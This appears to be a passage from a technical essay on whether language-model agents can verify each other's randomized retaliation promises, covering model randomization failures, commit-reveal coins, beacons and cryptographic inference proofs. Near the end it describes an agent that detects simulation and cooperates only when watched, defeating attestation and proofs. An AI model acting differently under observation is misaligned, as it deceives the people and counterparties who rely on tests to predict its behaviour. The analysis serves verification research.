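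Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, ran a tournament of strategies written in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, either splits 60 equally with the other or keeps it all. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' strategies and applies the dictator's. Glass counts payoffs on a logarithmic scale, so half the money is worth 3.43 and all of it 4.11. Nine strategies played each other and themselves in both roles, which took 81 decisions. These are five of them:

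| Strategy | Rule as dictator | Total payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mirror (1st) | Share if the other would share with me | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition (2nd) | Share with cooperators, but not with those who also share with defectors | 59.01 |
| Chivalry (3rd) | Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.65 |
| Generous (8th) | Always share | 48.08 |
| Selfish (9th) | Always take | 40.43 |

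Mirror is the plain copying program written in prose, so when two Mirrors play each other, mutual sharing and mutual taking should both be consistent outcomes. Claude chose to share even though Mirror has no grounding probability, reasoning that reciprocal strategies are cooperative in nature. Glass thinks this is the correct reading, since people who write such strategies usually intend cooperation. But the choice depended on the model interpreting the prompts, so a model with different tendencies could settle on mutual taking, and an opponent who read only the prompts would have no warning.

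Glass repeated the 81 decisions with two newer models to see how much the results depend on the model's weights. GPT-5.6 Sol differed from Claude Opus 4.6 on two decisions, and Claude Fable 5 differed from it on three, all of them borderline cases. That is reassuring for short, honest strategies, but none of the nine strategies was written to mislead its reader. Claude Fable 5's safety filters also wrongly flagged Chivalry's text as a cybersecurity risk and blocked eight decisions, a kind of failure that ordinary code doesn't have. An older model made those decisions instead.

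Two well-meaning punishers in the tournament, the coalition and Chivalry, also punish each other. The coalition takes from Generous because Generous rewards defectors. Chivalry protects Generous by taking from the coalition, and the coalition takes from Chivalry. Each gets 4.11 from their encounter instead of the 6.87 it would get if both shared. Glass points out that dictators who could choose any split could punish in proportion to the offence, with less than a tenth of the loss. Taking with a set probability would also soften the punishment, but none of the nine strategies randomizes.

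### Models as players in 2026

In Glass's tournament, the models applied rules and had no payoffs of their own. In *CoopEval* (2026), language models play social dilemmas for themselves, with help from mechanisms such as contracts that attach payments to actions. According to Glass, the models that reasoned better defected more readily in one-shot games. He suggests they might cooperate if they could read each other's strategies, though his experiment can't confirm this.

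*When Transparency Backfires* (2026) tests punishment without readable code. Each group of five language-model players has a leader who can fine free riders, and the members can see each other's past conduct but not each other's prompts. Models may struggle to randomize punishment unaided, since recent models in *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) failed to match the equilibrium probabilities in a simple guessing game.

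Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested only models from 2025 or earlier, so the SPARC scores are best read as a lower bound on what models can do now. Levine notes that by September 2026 an automated pipeline was writing computer-checked proofs of cooperation between pairs of programs. That is far harder than predicting ten moves of a 76-line strategy. Current models could surely write an ε-grounded FairBot on request, since it takes only a few lines, but whether they would think of it themselves is untested. Researchers could test this by giving models the opponent's code and a random number generator in a one-round game, where there are no earlier moves to rely on.

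## Could language-model agents verify each other's randomized commitments?

A language-model agent could make the same kind of promise as the short programs in earlier sections: "If your agent defects, I retaliate with probability 0.4." In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, that is enough to deter a selfish opponent. But the opponent has to believe the promise, and there are four things to check:

1. The agent that acts is the one its owner disclosed, with the same weights, prompt and tools.
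2. Both sides can tell whether the trigger has occurred. "Your agent defects" could refer to the game itself, to one simulation or to most of a hundred simulations.
3. The coin has a 40% chance of landing on "retaliate", and the owner tossed it only once.
4. The agent does what the coin dictates.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, retaliating raises the owner's payoff by 1, so an owner might toss again after a result of "cooperate". One secret second toss raises the retaliation rate from 40% to 64%. In other games, punishing lowers the owner's own payoff, as when a player refuses an unfair offer. An owner might then toss again after "retaliate", which lowers the rate from 40% to 16%.

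### Why watching the agent isn't enough

If an agent doesn't retaliate against a single defection, that is only weak evidence that it never retaliates, because an honest agent also lets a defection pass 60% of the time. Nine unpunished defections in a row would be much stronger evidence, because an honest agent would allow them only about 1% of the time.

Smaller deceptions are harder to detect. A retaliation probability of 0.3 is too low to deter defection in this game, but distinguishing it from 0.4 with error rates near 1% would take about 490 defections, and a one-round game allows at most one. The opponent therefore needs a way to check the randomization directly.

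### Can the model toss its own coin?

The simplest design states the promise in the prompt and lets the model randomize, but language models randomize badly. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times to choose between two options with probabilities of 70% and 30%. It chose the more likely option every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave the right percentages.

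Asking a model for a random number before it decides whether to retaliate doesn't help much. When Jang and colleagues asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls. Its random numbers between 0 and 1 clustered around 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.11. If those numbers followed a bell curve, an agent meant to retaliate 40% of the time, by doing so whenever its number was below 0.4, would retaliate only about 9% of the time.

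Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more varied, doesn't solve the problem either. On some tasks, GPT-4o favoured one answer so strongly that a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, but the maximum is 2. Training models to follow instructions seems partly responsible. In one family of open models, the errors grew at every stage of that training.

Newer models have the same problem. One experiment in *Do Language Models Mix?* gave six models a probability for each of two actions. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the more likely action every time the probabilities were unequal, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. The experiment didn't include a probability of 0.4, but a model that behaves this way would never retaliate at 0.4 and always retaliate at 0.6.

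Showing the models their earlier choices made some of them choose the action a nearly fixed number of times per sequence. With a stated probability of 1/3, Gemma 4 chose the action exactly three times in 44 of 48 ten-decision sequences. An opponent who noticed this could wait for the third punishment and then defect safely for the rest of the sequence.

A random-number tool largely fixed the problem. The table gives each model's average error in percentage points over nine stated probabilities, next to the error that a perfect randomizer would show by chance in a sample of the same size:

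| Model | Without the tool | With the tool | Perfect randomizer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

But the models didn't always use the tool when they had to choose their own strategy in a game. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions when the prizes were symmetric, but in only 7% when one prize was larger. Even with the tool available, four of the six models played in ways that would have let an opponent who knew their habits earn roughly 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff.

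Another common workaround, according to *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), is to have the model write code that calls a random-number library. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) warns that such code often sets a fixed seed, so it produces the same numbers on every run. With the popular seed 42, Python's built-in generator always starts with 0.639 and NumPy's older generator with 0.375. An agent that retaliates when the first number is below 0.4 would never retaliate with Python's generator and always retaliate with NumPy's.

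### Leaving the decision to a small program

A safer design takes the decision away from the model. A short program receives the trigger and the coin, and its output is the action:

```
Respond(opponent_defected, coin):
    if opponent_defected and coin < 40:
        return Defect
    return Cooperate
```

Here the coin flip is a random whole number from 0 to 99. The model can still negotiate or plan, but it can't skip the flip or override the result. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner similarly argue for agents that submit code, because people can inspect and test code, and sometimes formally verify it, in ways they can't with a network's weights.

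If the code and its inputs are public, the opponent can check the result by running the program again. An owner who wants to keep an input private can supply a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly. The proof should take little computation for such a short rule. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports that a proof for a language model with about 250,000 parameters took 14 seconds to produce on a laptop and half a second to check.

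The program must also control something that matters, such as a payment account, or the owner could ignore its output. And it needs a trigger that software can recognize. A program can easily check whether a payment arrived by noon, but not whether the other side negotiated in bad faith. If a language model has to judge that, the opponent must be able to verify the model too.

### A coin that neither player controls

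The owner shouldn't supply the coin alone, and neither should the opponent. They can produce it together by a method called commit and reveal, which uses hashes (short fingerprints of data). In practice, nobody can work backwards from a hash or find different data with the same one. The protocol has five steps:

1. Each player secretly picks a whole number from 0 to 99 and a long random string.
2. Each publishes a hash of their number and string together.
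3. The opponent's agent acts.
4. If it defected, both players reveal their numbers and strings, and each checks the other's against the published hash.
5. They add the two numbers and keep the last two digits. The owner's agent retaliates if the result is below 40.

Suppose the owner picked 73 and the opponent picked 58. The sum is 131, so the result is 31 and the agent retaliates. If the opponent had picked 81, the sum would have been 154 and the result 54, so the agent would have cooperated. As with Cooper and colleagues' combined strings, one random pick is enough to make all 100 results equally likely, so neither player has to trust the other. The long strings are necessary because without them anyone could hash all 100 possible numbers and look for a match.

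The opponent must act before anyone reveals a number. If it knew the result in advance, it could defect only when the coin would land on "cooperate", and would average 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6. In a one-round game where the agent retaliates against a simulated defection, the opponent has to submit its final program before the numbers are revealed. Cooper and colleagues' strings, by contrast, are visible in the programs' text from the start.

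Whoever reveals second can still work out the result first and refuse to reveal if they dislike it, so the agreement needs a deadline and a penalty for missing it. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, retaliating benefits the owner and hurts the opponent. The agreement can therefore treat a refusal by the opponent as "retaliate" and a refusal by the owner as "cooperate", so that neither gains by refusing.

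A verifiable random function needs fewer messages. The owner holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key before the game. For any input, such as the game's identification number, the secret key produces exactly one random-looking output, along with a proof that anyone can check with the public key. The opponent can't predict the output, and the owner can't draw again because the same input always gives the same result. But an owner who controls the input could calculate results in advance and choose an input that gives a favorable one. The opponent can prevent this by adding its own random number to the input after the owner publishes the key.

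With a public randomness beacon, the players don't need secret numbers. A group of organizations jointly runs one such beacon, drand, which publishes a new signed random number every few seconds. The players agree in advance to use, say, the first number after noon, and the opponent has to act before noon. Neither player can retry, because everyone sees the same number. But they have to trust the operators not to collude to learn the number early and pass it on.

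All three methods take a negligible amount of computing. Any of them would have let the employee in *Probabilistic Negotiation* prove the result of the private die roll.

### Is this the model the owner disclosed?

Checking which model an agent runs is harder than checking its random draw. The three main approaches are to use hardware attestation to verify the software, rerun the model, or have the owner supply a cryptographic proof.

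With hardware attestation, a secure chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key from its manufacturer. The opponent checks the signature and compares the hash with one computed from the disclosed weights, prompt and code. The model runs at close to its normal speed, so attestation needs the least extra computation of any way to verify a large model. But the opponent has to trust the chip. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that this means trusting the manufacturer's keys and firmware and the chip's resistance to physical snooping. Attestation also works only on certain graphics processors, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

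An opponent with its own copy of the model can rerun it on the same input and random seed, but an exact match is rarely possible because computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large model produced 80 different replies to the same input in 1,000 runs, even though it always picked the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also found differences between 1,000 replies generated with identical seeds, mostly at a few points in the text. Specialized software can remove most of this variation if both sides use the same hardware and code.

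Verification doesn't always require an exact match. Karvonen and colleagues compare a provider's reply with a trusted copy of the model token by token and find that more than 98% of tokens match. Within 300 tokens, they can detect that a provider has stored the weights at lower precision to cut costs. But a decision to retaliate may depend on a single token, and one mismatch could occur without any cheating. This should rarely matter if the prompt contains both the rule and the result of the coin toss, because the correct action should then be far more likely than any other, and small rounding differences wouldn't change it.

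Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust a chip or rerun the model. The owner first publishes a commitment to the weights, similar to a hash, and later proves that those weights produced a particular reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced one such system, FlashProve. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes another and compares the two:

| | Sable | FlashProve |
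| --- | --- | --- |
| Model tested | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters |
| Extra computation | 41 to 50 times as long as running the model | about 70 to 95 times |
| Size of a proof | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 18.8 MB per request |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |
| Checks random sampling | Yes | No |

The figure for FlashProve's extra computation comes from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). An older system, zkLLM, took 249 to 341 times as long as running a 7-billion-parameter model, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026).

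In Sable, a 4,096-token proof takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and costs 6.4 cents. An opponent can check it in 19 seconds on a single CPU core. The agent that the opponent can verify differs slightly from the original, because the owner has to serve a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. The two versions pick the same most likely token 86% of the time.

Sable also proves that the model sampled its reply correctly, using a seed that depends on a number from the client, so the owner can't generate several replies and keep the one they prefer. But correct sampling doesn't make the decision random if the model almost always gives the same answer. Sable's proof would still be valid for a model with a 0% chance of retaliating.

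It is better to put the result of the coin toss in the prompt and have the model give its most likely answer. This also suits FlashProve, which by default checks only whether a single token was the most likely one. That token could be the action.

Methods that need less computing power check only part of the computation, which leaves serious gaps for this promise. Song's FlashProve-Next works with unmodified model servers, hides the weights and prompts, and checks a random sample of the computation and the tokens. At its default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass, and one replaced token would be enough to reverse a decision to retaliate. Stricter settings need more samples (2,073 instead of 315 to lower the limit from 50% to 10%) and still don't protect every token. The system also doesn't stop a provider from redrawing its own random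 number or check whether a tool's output is true, so a coin flip from the owner's own tool could be false even if the proof was valid.

Other partial checks make similar trade-offs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) opens only the values along a path through the network. Its method commits to a whole run in 5.8 milliseconds, while a full zkLLM proof for Llama-2-7B took 388 seconds. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a sample of a model's layers, for models with up to 70 billion parameters. Its experiments cover providers that retry until the sample suits them, and the use of a beacon to choose the sample.

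### What the checks leave open

A proof about one reply doesn't stop the owner from replacing the agent, retraining it or switching it off between the defection and the retaliation. One remedy is a deposit that the owner forfeits unless they show that the agreed program ran and that the action followed its output. The deposit has to exceed what the owner could gain by breaking the promise. For example, an owner who has promised to refuse a demand for 8 out of 10 would gain 2 by accepting it, so the deposit must be more than 2.

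Hashes also have CliqueBot's weakness. Any edit to the prompt changes the hash, whether it corrects a typo or deletes the promise, so the opponent has to verify the agent again after each update, even if its behaviour is the same.

Owners of valuable models will want to keep the weights secret, so Sable isn't suitable for them. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights of a closed model. A proof that hides the weights shows that the owner used the committed model, but not what the model would do in other situations. The opponent can't simulate the model privately and has to send test questions through the owner, who can see them. Kovařík and colleagues point out that an owner who wants to be trusted might make their agent easier to analyse, or pay part of the cost of analysing it. But a paid inspector would be tempted to do a less thorough job and keep some of the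 money.

The hardest problem, which also affects the ε-grounded FairBot, is an agent that recognizes when it is being simulated and cooperates only then. Its opponent's simulations never show the defection that would trigger punishment. Attestation and proofs don't solve this, because both would correctly confirm that the same disclosed model cooperated in the simulation and defected in the real game. Players can avoid the problem by retaliating only against what the opponent actually did, but this is impossible in a one-round game with simultaneous moves, where they can respond only to predictions.

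### What two owners could build now

The promise is practical today if software can recognize the trigger and the retaliation comes after the defection. Suppose two owners' agents agree to exchange files by noon, and the penalty for failing to deliver is a fine taken from a deposit. The owners could publish the short program, put the deposits under its control and take the coin flip from a randomness beacon. Neither owner would need to know anything about the other's language model.

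They could also have an open-weight model judge less clear-cut triggers, such as whether a delivered report meets its specification. At Sable's prices, a proof of that judgment would cost a few cents and take a minute or two. The proof would confirm which model made the judgment, but not that the judgment was sound, so the owners should agree on the model and the exact question beforehand.

Two large models that simulate each other would need a chain of proofs. At ε = 0.1, a chain has ten calls on average. If each reply were 4,096 tokens long, proving all ten with Sable would take about 15 minutes on one graphics processor and cost 64 cents. Each owner would also have to let the other run their model, which companies that keep their weights secret are unlikely to accept.

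FlashProve shows that the owner of a closed model can prove that a one-token decision came from the model without revealing the weights. But no current method can prove that a large model's output will match its commitment on every possible input, or guarantee that the model behaves the same way in simulation as in the game.
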